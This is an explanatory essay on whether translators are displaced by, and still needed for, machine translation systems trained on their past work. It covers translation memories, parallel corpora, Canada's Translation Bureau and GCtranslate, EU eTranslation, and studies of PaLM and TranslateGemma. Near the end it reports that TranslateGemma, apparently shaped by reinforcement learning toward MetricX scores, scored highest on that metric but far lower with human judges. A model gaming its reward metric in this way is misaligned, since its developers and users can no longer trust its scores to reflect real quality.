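# Translators and the AI trained on their past work: the circularity problem in labour markets

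## What does it mean for translators to be replaced by their own past work?

Since the early 2000s, most developers of machine translation software have trained it largely on documents that human translators had already translated. The resulting systems now do work that clients used to order from translators. In *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, the translation scholar Masaru Yamada (2026) calls this a circularity because translators are losing their place to "an AI that has been trained on their own past labour". Some people add that the systems will get worse too, because they need a steady supply of new human translation and translators are leaving the trade. People often make both claims together, but the claims rest on different evidence, and the first does not imply the second.

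### The trade and its vocabulary

Translators work with written text, while interpreters work with speech or sign language. Official statistics often count them together, so a published figure for "translators and interpreters" can hide a fall in one occupation behind growth in the other.

Many clients buy written translation through an agency, which the trade prefers to call a "language service provider". A printer maker that wants its English manual in German, for example, sends it to an agency, which passes it to a translator. The translator may be an employee but is very often a freelancer, who usually earns a rate per word and may never deal with the client. According to Yamada, most agency contracts give the client or the agency the right to reuse the translation, and freelancers have too little bargaining power to object.

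Suppose a printer manual contains the sentence "Switch off the printer before opening the cover", and the translator writes "Schalten Sie den Drucker aus, bevor Sie die Abdeckung öffnen". Translation software divides the manual into units of about this size, called segments, and saves each English segment with its German translation in a database called a translation memory. A year later the client orders a translation of a scanner manual, which contains "Switch off the scanner before opening the cover". The software finds the old pair, and the translator changes *Drucker* to *Scanner*. The agency pays less than the full rate because the stored segment is a fuzzy match, meaning that it is similar but not identical to the new one. The translator's earlier work has lowered the price of the later work, even without machine translation. Yamada regards these discounts as a constant downward pressure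 on translators' pay.

Combining the translation memories of many translators, or matching a large body of published documents with their translations, produces a parallel corpus, in which each sentence is paired with its translation. Yamada points out that a translation memory happens to have the format that supervised machine learning requires, with the source sentence as the input and the human translation as the desired output. Agencies adopted translation memory software to keep terms consistent and speed up the work, but in using it they also built up a stock of training examples.

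Suppose the agency runs the scanner sentence through machine translation instead and gets "Schalten Sie den Scanner aus, bevor Sie den Deckel öffnen". The German is correct, but the rest of the manual calls the cover *Abdeckung*, so someone has to change *Deckel*. This kind of paid correction is called post-editing. It produces a new pair, the machine's draft and the human's correction, and Yamada counts such pairs as high-quality training material.

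### Three generations of machine translation

Older systems were rule-based. Linguists wrote their grammars and dictionaries by hand, which was slow and expensive, and the systems drew little on translators' work. In *The Ethics of Machine Translation* (2011), Dorothy Kenny recalled being quite comfortable with that technology as a teacher of translators, because it coexisted with human translation "without really rivalling" it. Kenny became uneasy only with the statistical systems that followed.

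Statistical machine translation grew out of experiments at IBM in the late 1980s. The software uses a parallel corpus, a collection of texts paired with their translations, to estimate which strings of words are likely translations of each other. It then picks a fluent combination using a model of the target language built from monolingual text. Translated documents were scarcer than monolingual text. Google hired the researcher Franz Och in 2004 to build such a system. According to Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), one attraction was the company's ability to crawl the web for texts that people had already translated.

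Neural machine translation, which Google began using on a large scale in 2016, also learns from pairs of sentences, but it spreads what it has learned across the numerical settings of a network, so tracing an output back to one translator is practically impossible.

A large language model learns to predict text from very large collections, most of them monolingual, and translation is one of its many tasks. Moorkens and Jannet (2026) report in *Translation and data ethics* that this ability now appears to emerge from the way the model aligns languages internally, rather than from parallel data. Yamada likewise accepts that parallel corpora are not the main training material for these models, though researchers still use them to improve translation. Today's language models also owe their underlying network design, the Transformer, to research on machine translation. Its inventors demonstrated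 it in 2017 by translating English into German and French.

Statistical machine translation systems sometimes visibly reproduced an individual translator's decision. Kenny retells a story of Och's in which Google Translate turned "Heath Ledger" into "Tom Cruise" in Spanish. Engineers traced this to a text in the training corpus that a human translator had written for readers in Argentina. The original mentioned Ledger only as an example of a famous film star, and the translator, doubting that the readers would know his name, replaced it with one they would. The choice was sensible in that text, but the software reused it elsewhere without the translator's reasoning.

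### Kenny, Lanier and Yamada on the problem

Kenny also stated the problem early. Asking whose interests an ethics of machine translation should weigh, Kenny listed translators, "whose production is used to train SMT systems" (statistical machine translation systems) and who risk being replaced by those systems. Kenny added that developers rely on translators for confidence in the data as well as for the data itself. They trust a parallel corpus to contain good translations because humans wrote them.

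Yamada's version, fifteen years later, describes replacement as under way and distinguishes four fears among translators. They may lose work, see a machine imitate their style and terminology, or find that developers have used their texts without permission, pay or credit. Most seriously, in Yamada's view, people may stop regarding translation as judgement and treat it as data processing. The circular complaint combines the loss of work with the unpaid training, but either can happen alone. For example, a translator can lose work to a cheaper colleague, or their texts can help train a free model for a language in which hardly any client would have paid for a translation.

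Around the time his book *Who Owns the Future?* was published in 2013, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Knowledge at Wharton that automatic translation was a "statistical pastiche" of older translations by real people, none of whom the companies had paid. Lanier argues in the book that automation always needs people because its data has to come from them. *The disruptive power of free* (Policy Options, 2013), an extract from the book, applies this argument to surgery. Robots may one day operate, but surgeons "will remain essential" as the source of the data, whether or not anyone pays them well for it.

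Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, argued that translators are "providing a new corpus every day", because slang, current events and the things people refer to change daily, so translators did not become superfluous after supplying an initial corpus. Lanier argues that they are "the opposite of a buggy whip" because translation services cannot run without them, whereas the buggy whip, the usual comparison for a dying trade, was no longer needed once cars had replaced carriages. In a 2017 NPR interview, published as WYSO's *History Of Our Time*, Lanier said that the services have to collect "translation examples every single day by the millions", and concluded that translators are "not actually obsolete". Lanier favours paying them for what the services take.

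Lanier's argument fits the technology of its time. The 2014 talk describes statistical translation software, which matches new documents phrase by phrase against examples of real translations. Such software has no good way to render a slang term that is missing from its examples, so fresh examples clearly helped. But Lanier gave NPR no measurement of how many the software needed or how quickly it would have become outdated without them. The argument also does not obviously apply to a language model that can be trained on ordinary monolingual text containing the new slang.

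When Lanier called the arrangement "totally non-sustainable", he was objecting to an economy in which more and more contributors go unpaid. The further claim that the translation services themselves will get worse assumes that translators who earn too little will stop translating, and that nobody else will produce what they used to produce.

### The displacement half and the supply half

The displacement half of the loop is the claim that models trained on translators' past work reduce demand for translators. The supply half is the claim that fewer translators produce less new human translation, which harms the models.

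Kenny's remark and Yamada's line about past labour cover only displacement. But elsewhere in the same paper, Yamada argues that new human translation is becoming a premium good as machine output fills the web. The underlying worry is model collapse, the loss of rare and varied content when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. Moorkens and Jannet also think human text on the web may run short, which could push developers towards synthetic data, meaning text generated by models.

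The distinction between the two halves of the problem matters because they have different implications. If the displacement half is true, translators have a complaint about fairness, however well the machines perform afterwards. If the supply half is also true, developers have a selfish reason to keep translators in work, and translators have something to bargain with. Yamada thinks translators have some leverage "in principle", but sees no institution through which they could use it.

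The printer maker's case shows how the displacement half can hold while the supply half fails. Suppose the agency trains a system on ten years of translation memories and stops sending work to the freelancer who wrote most of the German. The displacement half is then true for this freelancer. Losing the freelancer doesn't immediately make the system worse, because training copies text without using it up, and the agency still has the old translations. Problems can arise only with new material, such as a part in next year's printer that has no established German name. A new human translation would supply one, but so might an article in a German trade magazine, a customer's forum post, or a list of forty terms from the manufacturer's Munich office. If any of these other sources is enough, the supply half is false for this client, even though the freelancer has still lost the work.

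New translations may also keep coming from people whose jobs do not depend on the market price. The United Nations and the European Union, whose documents went into many early corpora, translate because their own rules require it. Post-editors also keep producing corrected text, although a corrected machine draft may be less useful to a developer than a translation from scratch.

Model collapse depends on how much machine output gets into the training data, and in what proportion to human text. It could therefore happen even if every translator stayed in work, because machine-translated web pages could still multiply. Lanier similarly argued in the 2014 talk that if people mostly choose from what recommendation software has already suggested, their choices give it too little new information to learn from. Contaminated training data can thus be a reason to expect models to get worse without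 being evidence that the shrinking of the profession is the cause.

The displacement half also has a weak point, because it combines a claim about where the models' ability came from with a claim about what the models do to the market. If a language model turned out to have learned to translate almost entirely from monolingual text, translators would lose just as much work to it, but "their own past work" would be a poor description of what had replaced them. That finding would damage the other half too, since a model that hardly used old translations is unlikely to need new ones. But a model that depended heavily on old translations may not need new ones either.

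Each link in the loop therefore needs its own test.

| Link in the loop | Half | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models' ability came from translators' work | Displacement | Removing human translations from the training data makes the output much worse | A model with almost no parallel text translates equally well |
| The models reduce demand for translators | Displacement | Jobs, orders or rates fall once good machine translation arrives, and fall further than in comparable work it does not affect | The same fall appears in work that machine translation does not affect |
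| Fewer translators means less new human translation | Supply | The volume of new human translation shrinks in the places where developers collect it | Public bodies, volunteers and post-editors keep the volume up |
| The models need new human translation | Supply | Models without recent translations do worse on new terms and events | Such models keep up by using monolingual text or synthetic data |

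Translators' orders and rates can respond to a new system within months. A shortage of new translation would take far longer to show in the models, since developers can go on reusing the translations they already hold. The first signs would probably be small errors, such as a slang word rendered literally or a ministry given its old name, and a general test of translation quality could easily miss them.

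## How does a translator's work become training data?

A translator's work usually reaches AI developers indirectly, through an agency, an employer's archive or a public website. Yamada divides this supply chain into four stages: delivery to an agency, the agency's own use or sale of the data, collection from the open web, and post-editing. The stages differ in who holds the file, what the translator was paid for, and whether the translator could have known about the later use.

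### Delivery to the agency

When a freelancer finishes the printer maker's manual, the fee is for the translation, but the agency usually gets the translation memory along with the German text. *Research Questions and a Proposal for the Future Governance of Translation Data* (Moorkens and Lewis, 2019) describes the handover of the memory as a matter of precedent, which happens whether or not the contract mentions ownership. The agency or the client then holds the file, whose legal status is often unclear, although some translators keep a copy.

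Translators know about this arrangement, and some like it. Many reuse their own old memories, and some accept that colleagues will draw on their work because they draw on their colleagues' work too. Moorkens and Lewis point out that this goodwill depends on a limit of the technology. A memory of sentences about printers produces few matches in a pharmaceutical contract, so anyone who benefits from it probably works in the same field as the person who wrote it. Machine translation removes that limit, because an agency can use a system trained on the printer manuals for very different subjects, including jobs that involve no translator. In Moorkens and Lewis's view, this is why translators who accepted the reuse of memories are uneasy about training.

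The standard file formats for translation memories can record who translated each segment. Agencies typically remove this information before they return a memory to the client or use it in another project. Keeping it could also cause trouble under European data protection law, because it identifies a person. Without it, however, translators have no practical way to attach conditions to their segments or get credit for them.

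### The agency's own system, or a sale

An agency with enough translation memories can train its own machine translation system. It pools the files from many jobs and removes duplicates and obvious errors. The training software then adjusts the network so that, given each source segment, the network assigns a higher probability to what the human translator wrote. Yamada reports that some large agencies do this on a massive scale, and that agencies also sell such data to third parties. The translator is paid for the original job and receives nothing more when the agency trains a system on the work or sells it as data.

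Stocks of past translations can be very large. Moorkens and Lewis mention the high valuation of one company that held more than 8.7 billion parallel segments in 222 languages. They add that companies specialising in machine translation rarely say explicitly that their product is based on human translation. A freelancer may therefore suspect that an agency has trained a system on their old jobs but be unable to confirm it. The general practice is well known, but translation memories and the systems are both private, so it is usually impossible to document that a particular system was trained on a particular person's file.

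### Public collections and the open web

Developers can also take translations that are already public. According to Yamada, they make extensive use of the collections OPUS, ParaCrawl and CCMatrix to train multilingual language models. The contents come from sources such as government publications, subtitles and volunteers' work.

OPUS is a library of parallel corpora assembled by others. It includes Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings with tens of millions of words in each of the larger languages, and translation memories that the European Commission has released from its own work on EU legislation. The ParaCrawl project searched the web for multilingual sites, matched each page with its counterpart, and then matched the sentences. This produced hundreds of millions of sentence pairs for the largest language combinations.

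CCMatrix, a collection built by researchers at Facebook, contains billions of sentence pairs. Software converts every sentence in a huge crawl of the web into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pairs sentences in different languages whose numbers are close together. It does not match pages first, so paired sentences may come from unrelated sites. One may be a human translation of the other, but two people may also have written them independently, or a machine may have produced one of them. The size of a web collection is therefore a poor measure of how much translators contributed to it.

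Even a carefully edited public record loses material when it is turned into training data. The Information Sciences Institute, a research centre in California, made the free corpus *Aligned Hansards of the 36th Parliament of Canada* from Canada's bilingual parliamentary debates. The House of Commons debates had about 1.9 million English sentences, from which the institute released 1.07 million sentence pairs. It released another 208,000 pairs from the Senate debates. The software that paired the sentences dropped passages in which a translator had merged or split sentences, and the institute warned users that some of the remaining pairs were mismatched.

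On this route, anyone can have a copy of the translated file. The people who translated it may have earned a public salary, a subtitling fee or nothing. A commercial translator's work also takes this route if the client puts the manual on its website. All of these translators could expect strangers to read the text, but they had no contract with the developers who later collected it. Yamada observes that the translators and developers do not know of each other.

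### Post-editing

Post-editing gives a developer a record of what the system got wrong and how a professional fixed it, which an ordinary translation memory lacks. In the scanner manual, the agency can keep the machine's *Deckel* beside the translator's *Abdeckung*. The client pays for a usable text, usually at a lower rate than for translation from scratch. Yamada argues that this pay does not cover the teaching involved and that the law does not recognise it.

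Adaptive systems use corrections immediately. Once the translator has confirmed *Abdeckung*, the draft of the next sentence about the cover can contain that word. Some of these systems adjust the network, while others leave it unchanged and look up earlier corrections as they translate, much as a translation memory does. In either case, the translator can see the correction appear in later drafts, but it is harder to know whether the agency or the software company also keeps it to train a later model.

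Post-editing is unusually well documented at the Canadian Parliament. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Adoption of Specialized MT Systems*, Simard, Leal-Wyss and colleagues (2026) analysed two and a half years of records from Hawkeye, a neural translation system. Canada's National Research Council built it for the Translation Bureau, the federal office whose staff translate parliamentary debates. The council trains Hawkeye only on parliamentary texts and their translations. In December 2025 these came to 26.8 million segments, with about 403 million words of English and 439 million of French. The council rebuilds the system from scratch three times a year, using everything available at that point.

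Translators can choose whether to start from Hawkeye's draft. They started from it for 16% of texts in May 2023 and 60% in December 2025. In the second half of 2025, 44% of translators rarely or never used the draft, while 41% used it almost all the time. Translations that started from the draft also stayed close to it. On a scale where 100 means identical wording, they scored 73 on average for similarity to the draft, compared with 55 when translators had not inserted it. Revisers made slightly fewer changes to translations that started from Hawkeye's draft, although this difference had mostly disappeared by 2025.

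For each passage, the records hold Hawkeye's version, the translator's draft and, if a reviser changed it, the final text. This is the kind of material Yamada describes, plus a second human correction. Simard and colleagues used the records to study how translators work, and they describe the training data as the parliamentary texts themselves, so the case does not show that the council trains Hawkeye on its logged mistakes.

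Each new version of Hawkeye uses all the available parliamentary data, which presumably includes translations that began as drafts from earlier versions. Their share must still be small. The records cover about 25 million words, and translators inserted Hawkeye's draft for just under half of the passages. That makes about 12 million words, or 3% of a corpus with some 400 million words on each side. The share of edited machine output is probably higher, because translators also pasted in text from other tools, which the records do not show.

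The proportion may well grow. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Respondents generally said their work was moving from translation towards post-editing.

### Canada: from Hansard to GCtranslate

The work of Canadian parliamentary translators also provided the data for the first statistical systems, long before Hawkeye. In the 1980s, IBM's Watson Research Center received a computer tape of fourteen years of Hansard, the official record of debates, in English and French. By some reports it held more than 100 million words. According to the Canadian magazine The Walrus, nobody is quite sure who sent the tape or whether they had permission.

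Brown et al. (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, set out the method that IBM developed. The software receives a sentence T and searches for the sentence S in the other language that gives the highest value of

Pr(S) × Pr(T | S)

The first term, Pr(S), is the probability that someone would write S, and it comes from the model of fluent language. The second term, Pr(T | S), is the probability that a translator would translate S as T, which IBM estimated from Hansard. Bayes' theorem says that the probability of S given T is the product of these two terms divided by the probability of T. T is the same for every candidate, so the product alone ranks the candidates correctly.

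The translators' habits directly shaped these estimates. When members of Parliament shout "Hear, hear!", the French Hansard renders it as "Bravo!", so IBM's software estimated that the French for "hear" was almost always *bravo*.

The translators who wrote the French text were public servants, paid to produce a record of Canada's Parliament in both official languages. They could hardly have foreseen that IBM would use it to train a translation system. The link between their work and that system is as well documented as any in the history of machine translation, except that it is unclear how IBM got the tape.

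The Translation Bureau later built up a much larger stock of its own. Zepporah Toh, a senior director for AI in the department that runs the bureau, traced this history in the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026). The bureau adopted translation memories around 2000 and introduced a centralised memory called the Megacorpus in 2010. Its translators got neural machine translation in 2017 and custom-trained systems in 2020. In June 2025 the bureau launched GCtranslate, which lets public servants translate documents themselves. Toh explained that staff had grown impatient with waits of days or weeks and had started pasting text into free websites, which created a security risk.

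The Government of Canada's news release *GCtranslate* (2025) describes the tool's training material as the Translation Bureau's corpus of 8 billion words. The bureau's slides for public servants, also titled *GCtranslate*, add that all of it is Canadian content translated by the bureau's own translators. At its professionals' 2025–26 pace, the bureau would need about 32 years to produce that much text, or 16 if the 8 billion words include both languages.

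The tool also continues to use the translators' work. They assess its output, and in *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), the Government of Canada promised to retrain it periodically on "professionally curated data", partly to keep its vocabulary up to date. The Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* calls the expertise of the bureau's professionals and the bureau's data "key to the tool's value and reliability". In this case, the employer holds every file and paid for the work through salaries. Today's staff can read about the training in a press release, but the translators who filled the first translation memories in 2000 had no such notice.

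### The planned cuts at the Translation Bureau

In March 2025, three months before the tool's launch, *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau* (The Canadian Press, 2025) reported on the bureau's five-year business plan, which would cut 339 positions by 2030, almost 25% of its workforce. The bureau plans to do this by leaving posts empty when people retire or resign, though Bowker and Rodrigues call it a layoff.

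The stated aim is to keep the bureau financially viable, since it charges other departments for its work and they are ordering less. Management cited "an overall drop" in demand for traditional translation, with departments turning to free internet tools or paying for their own AI tools. The number of words the bureau processed had fallen by 1.34% in 2022–23 and 7.78% in 2023–24, and the government expected a further fall of 9.38% in 2024–25. It attributed this to machine translation, changes in government spending and higher bureau prices, without separating their effects. For 2025–26 it expected a further fall of only 2.36%, because of an election and another price increase.

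The bureau's management named machine translation as one reason for the cuts, which is better evidence of its effect than a fall in orders after a new tool arrives. But the tool cannot have been GCtranslate, which the bureau had not yet released. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* also describes falling demand and widespread use of free services while the bureau was still developing its own tool. The free services may have been trained partly on Canadian government translations, since Hansard has long circulated among researchers, but nobody has traced the lost orders to software trained on the bureau's work.

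The bureau's figures since then have fallen more steeply than the plan forecast. The Government of Canada's *The Translation Bureau* gives 371 million words for 2023–24, and the bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025* gives about 325 million for 2024–25, 12% less. The fall in 2025–26 was larger.

| Translation Bureau | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words translated by professionals | 325 million | 253 million | −22% |
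| of which for departments and agencies | 262.7 million | 210 million | −20% |
| of which for Parliament | 59.7 million | 43 million | −28% |
| Employees in March | 1,269 | 1,172 | −8% |
| Translators in March | 730 | 683 | −6% |
| Student translators during the year | 69 | 36 | −48% |

By the end of June 2026, GCtranslate had processed about 380 million words, more than the professionals had translated in the whole previous financial year. The *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, from the Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada, instructs government institutions to use the tool for AI translation as soon as they have access.

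Not all of those words were work that translators lost. Toh said that employees use the tool for everyday texts that "never even went to the Bureau". The bureau's figures support this. About 93% of the translations that professionals did for departments were from English into French, compared with only 70% of GCtranslate's. A much larger share of the tool's translations is therefore into English, which suggests that it handles a different mix of texts. The election also reduced the work for Parliament, and departments were facing higher prices. GCtranslate probably took some orders from the bureau's translators, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

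For the period before June 2025, the bureau blames machine translation in its own plan, but it is uncertain what that software was trained on. The government has said exactly what its own tool was trained on, but nobody has measured how many orders that tool displaced after June 2025.

The plan was still in force in October 2026, when The Canadian Press asked the department about it for *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). A spokesperson, Mario Morneau, said that the final number could vary with demand and that the reduction would also cover administrative and management jobs. The translators' union, CAPE, rejects the plan because of its effect on quality. In *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025), it argued that fewer translators would have to work faster, and that French speakers would suffer most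 because the bureau translates mainly into French. The official languages commissioner, Kelly Burke, accepts that AI can be useful but wants a qualified professional involved to prevent errors.

### The European Union: the Commission's archive and eTranslation

The European Commission has a similar archive in many more languages. A 1958 rule requires EU law to exist in all official languages, now 24. In 2024 the Commission's translation department produced 2.34 million pages, more than half of them for law-making. Its staff translated 70% of the pages and outside contractors the rest.

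The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) describes the translation department's archive of over 20 years of translations as a "treasure trove of high-quality data". The department uses this archive to develop eTranslation, the Commission's machine translation service. Its translators use eTranslation's output as a starting point for their own texts and add to the archive every day, so the translators' work and the software influence each other within one institution. Small businesses, charities, universities and public administrations can use the service free of charge, so its effects may reach translators who have never worked for the EU.

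The European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026) reports that eTranslation processed 19 million pages in 2017, 197 million in 2023 and 890 million in 2025. The 2025 total was about 350 times the department's human output of 2.5 million pages. Hardly any of the machine-translated pages can be work that the department's translators would otherwise have done. Most would presumably have gone untranslated or been translated with another company's software.

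The department's staff fell only slightly, from 1,944 in 2024 to 1,895 in 2025, while its output rose by almost 7%. Machine drafts could explain this by speeding up the work, but so could sending more pages to contractors. The Commission gives no reason for the smaller staff, and a fall of 2.5% in one year is too small to support much of a conclusion.

Contractors have less protection than permanent staff, and figures for employees would not show a collapse in contractors' orders. CNN reported in January 2026 on Timothy McKeon, a freelance Irish-language translator for EU institutions whose income fell by about 70% as that work dried up. McKeon can testify directly to the loss and blames AI for it, but a freelancer usually cannot see why an institution stopped sending orders. Establishing the cause would require the institution's records of what it outsourced and what it translated by machine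 instead.

McKeon now refuses post-editing because the corrections train the software. Corrected drafts are indeed useful training material, whether or not a particular client uses them that way. But refusing post-editing withholds less than it might seem to if the client keeps an archive like the Commission's, because translations written from scratch will go into it too, and developers will probably learn at least as much from them.

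## How far do current translation models still depend on human translations?

Canada's Hawkeye was trained to translate on 26.8 million segments of parliamentary text. General language models also translate between English and French, although nobody assembled a corpus like that for them. Their training data still includes human translations, but they seem to need far fewer. Developers also increasingly want translators to judge machine output.

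### Learning from pairs and from monolingual text

A dedicated translation system learns from sentence pairs. Take "Switch off the scanner before opening the cover" and the translator's German version. For each position in the German sentence, the network estimates how probable every word in its vocabulary is, given the English sentence and the German words so far. The training software then calculates a penalty called the loss:

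loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the English sentence, and y₁ to yₙ are the words the translator wrote. If the network gives *Abdeckung* a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.6, it adds only 0.5. The software reduces the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its estimates. *Deckel* would also be correct German, but giving it a high probability does not reduce the loss, because the translator chose *Abdeckung*.

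A language model trains on a similar loss, but without x. It predicts each word from the words before it:

loss = −[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

An article about printers in a German trade magazine teaches the model German and some facts about printers, but doesn't show it how to translate a sentence. Other pages print an English sentence with its German translation underneath. When the model reaches the German on such a page, the preceding words include the English, so the model in effect learns from a sentence pair, although nobody has labelled it as one.

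Monolingual text also helps models translate. A model uses one set of parameters for all its languages, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar internal representations, so a modest number of translations can connect a large vocabulary across languages. Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2025), in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, explain that a language model does not need much parallel data for the two languages it is translating between. It can usually translate reasonably well by combining monolingual text in both languages with whatever parallel data it has seen.

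### Back-translation

Developers of dedicated translation systems were already using monolingual text before large language models became dominant. In 2016 Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch introduced back-translation for neural systems. To improve an English-to-German system, developers first train a German-to-English system on the available human translations and use it to translate a large amount of ordinary German text into English. Each German sentence and its machine translation then become a training example for the English-to-German system. The English may be clumsy, but the system is learning to produce the German, which people wrote.

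*Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2025) describes a later variant in which a language model writes the monolingual text as well. In one specialised field, this improved translation from Arabic into English by about 5 to 6 BLEU points and from English into Arabic by 2 to 3. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation.

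Back-translation lets a developer do more with a given stock of human translations, but the developer still needs some to train the reverse system. It also helps little with a slang word that doesn't appear in those translations, because the reverse system will probably mistranslate it into English.

### The accidental translations in PaLM's training data

PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, could translate even though nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations that had entered its training text by accident. Their software identified passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, then matched sentences within each passage by meaning. Only 0.34% of passages contained a translated pair, but the training text was so large that this came to more than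 30 million pairs, slightly more than the segments in Hawkeye's corpus.

The pairs were good enough to train a conventional translation system. Briakou and colleagues trained one to translate from French into English on 3.3 million of them, and it scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard parallel corpus.

They then tested how much these translations mattered by training smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on different selections of the text. In one run, they replaced the blocks containing detected translations, about 0.5% of the total, with bilingual text that contained none. In further runs, they removed all the detected bilingual text, and finally everything that was not English. The table gives the average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without any examples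 in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without detected translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any detected bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations lowered the smaller model's score by 59% and the larger model's by less than 8%. With five example translations in the prompt, the scores fell by 40% and 10%. Removing the remaining foreign-language text lowered the larger model's score more than removing the translations had. Even the "English only" model could translate a little, but only from languages in the Latin script. It presumably benefited from vocabulary shared with English and from foreign text that the filters had missed.

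The 8-billion-parameter model depended more on translations for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or translation available. With five examples in the prompt, its score for translating them into English fell by about a quarter, from 6.6 to 5.0, but even at 6.6 it could barely translate.

These results weaken the first link in the loop for large language models. Hawkeye learned to translate directly from translators' work, but the 8-billion-parameter model kept most of its ability on high-resource languages, those with plenty of text and translation, after nearly all the complete translated sentences were removed from its training data. The software could not detect translated phrases within sentences, so any such phrases remained. Briakou and colleagues also did not repeat the experiment at PaLM's full size, so the claim that the dependence keeps shrinking as models grow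 is an extrapolation.

### How many pairs are enough?

A developer can also add translations deliberately after the main training. Lin, Martins and Schütze (2024), in *A Recipe of Parallel Corpora Exploitation for Multilingual Large Language Models*, did this with BLOOM, an open model with 7.1 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 to 50,000 sentence pairs from OPUS, pairing English with Arabic, Spanish, Hindi, Vietnamese and Chinese. They kept the total amount of training the same, so the model went through a set of 1,000 pairs fifty times and a set of 50,000 once. They scored the results with CometKiwi, a program that estimates translation quality.

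| Added sentence pairs | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| 10,000 | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| 50,000 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

Most of the small improvement came from the first thousand pairs, and translation into English did not improve. The quality of the pairs mattered more than having tens of thousands. When Lin and colleagues used 10,000 pairs without filtering out bad translations, the score for translation into English fell to 71.7, below the original model's.

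"Zero" here means that Lin and colleagues added no pairs. BLOOM had probably already seen accidental translations, as PaLM had. Lin and colleagues also used a training method that adjusts only a small set of additional parameters, and more pairs might help more if the whole network could change. Still, 10,000 pairs is tiny next to Hawkeye's corpus. A freelancer who translates 2,000 words a day, at 20 words a sentence, would produce that many in about 100 working days.

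In January 2026, Google released open translation models that used mostly synthetic pairs for their main languages. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the developers started with Gemma 3, a general language model, and sampled a million passages of monolingual text for each language pair. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, translated each passage twice. The developers kept the passages where the two translations differed most in quality in a particular direction, since these seemed likely to gain most from further attempts. Gemini then translated each remaining passage 128 times, and the scoring program MetricX selected the best translation, yielding up to 10,000 examples for each language pair.

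For additional low-resource languages, the developers instead used human translations from two existing collections, SMOL (123 languages) and GATITOS (170 languages).

Professional translators then marked errors in translations by Gemma 3 and the largest TranslateGemma model in ten language pairs, and the models received penalty points for those errors. The penalty fell from 4.7 with Gemma 3 to 3.1 with TranslateGemma for English into Marathi, and from 5.2 to 4.2 for English into Swahili. It hardly changed for English into German, and it rose from 11.6 to 13.4 for Japanese into English because TranslateGemma mistranslated more names.

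The synthetic pairs pass on whatever Gemini learned from human translations in its own training. TranslateGemma therefore shows that a developer can improve a model without commissioning new human translations for every language, but it doesn't show that a model could have learned to translate without any human translations.

### From translations to ratings

After training TranslateGemma on these pairs, its developers used reinforcement learning, in which programs scored the model's translations and further training made high-scoring ones more likely. One of these programs was MetricX. Another, AutoMQM, had been trained on errors that people marked in translations for the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) between 2020 and 2023.

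Those annotations use a method called MQM, in which an annotator highlights each error and records its type and severity. A common weighting gives 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In the scanner manual, an annotator might mark *Deckel* as a minor terminology error. In a simpler method, ESA, the annotator leaves out the error types but adds an overall score from 0 to 100. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes the two methods as the de facto gold standards in WMT's evaluations.

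A translation gives a model one person's rendering of one text, while a collection of ratings can train a program that scores any number of new translations, including in languages the annotators never saw. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* used such a program in place of human preferences when training a multilingual system. The system improved in all its languages, even though the researchers applied this training to only some of them.

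Rating translations is also paid work, and developers are automating it too. *Beyond Prompts* presents evaluators based on language models, the best of which matched expert annotators at finding errors for about a twentieth of the cost. But the researchers had to collect new expert annotations of English–Russian translations to show this.

Automatic scores can also be badly wrong. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used seven models to translate 3,277 documents from the 2026 WMT contest, and scoring programs to choose the best version of each. For about 145 documents, the programs chose a version in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because fluent Russian scored better than correct Kazakh. In a separate check on the previous year's translations, the programs' choice between two translations matched that of human judges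 only 56% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

MetricX, the program that had helped train TranslateGemma, gave it the best average score of the seven models. But human judges gave the TranslateGemma translations that Kanojia and colleagues had selected an average of 54 out of 100, compared with 81 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The MetricX and human scores most likely differ because training had made TranslateGemma good at producing translations that MetricX scores highly. TranslateGemma also ran with its own fixed prompt, which may have lowered its scores where the contest gave special instructions.

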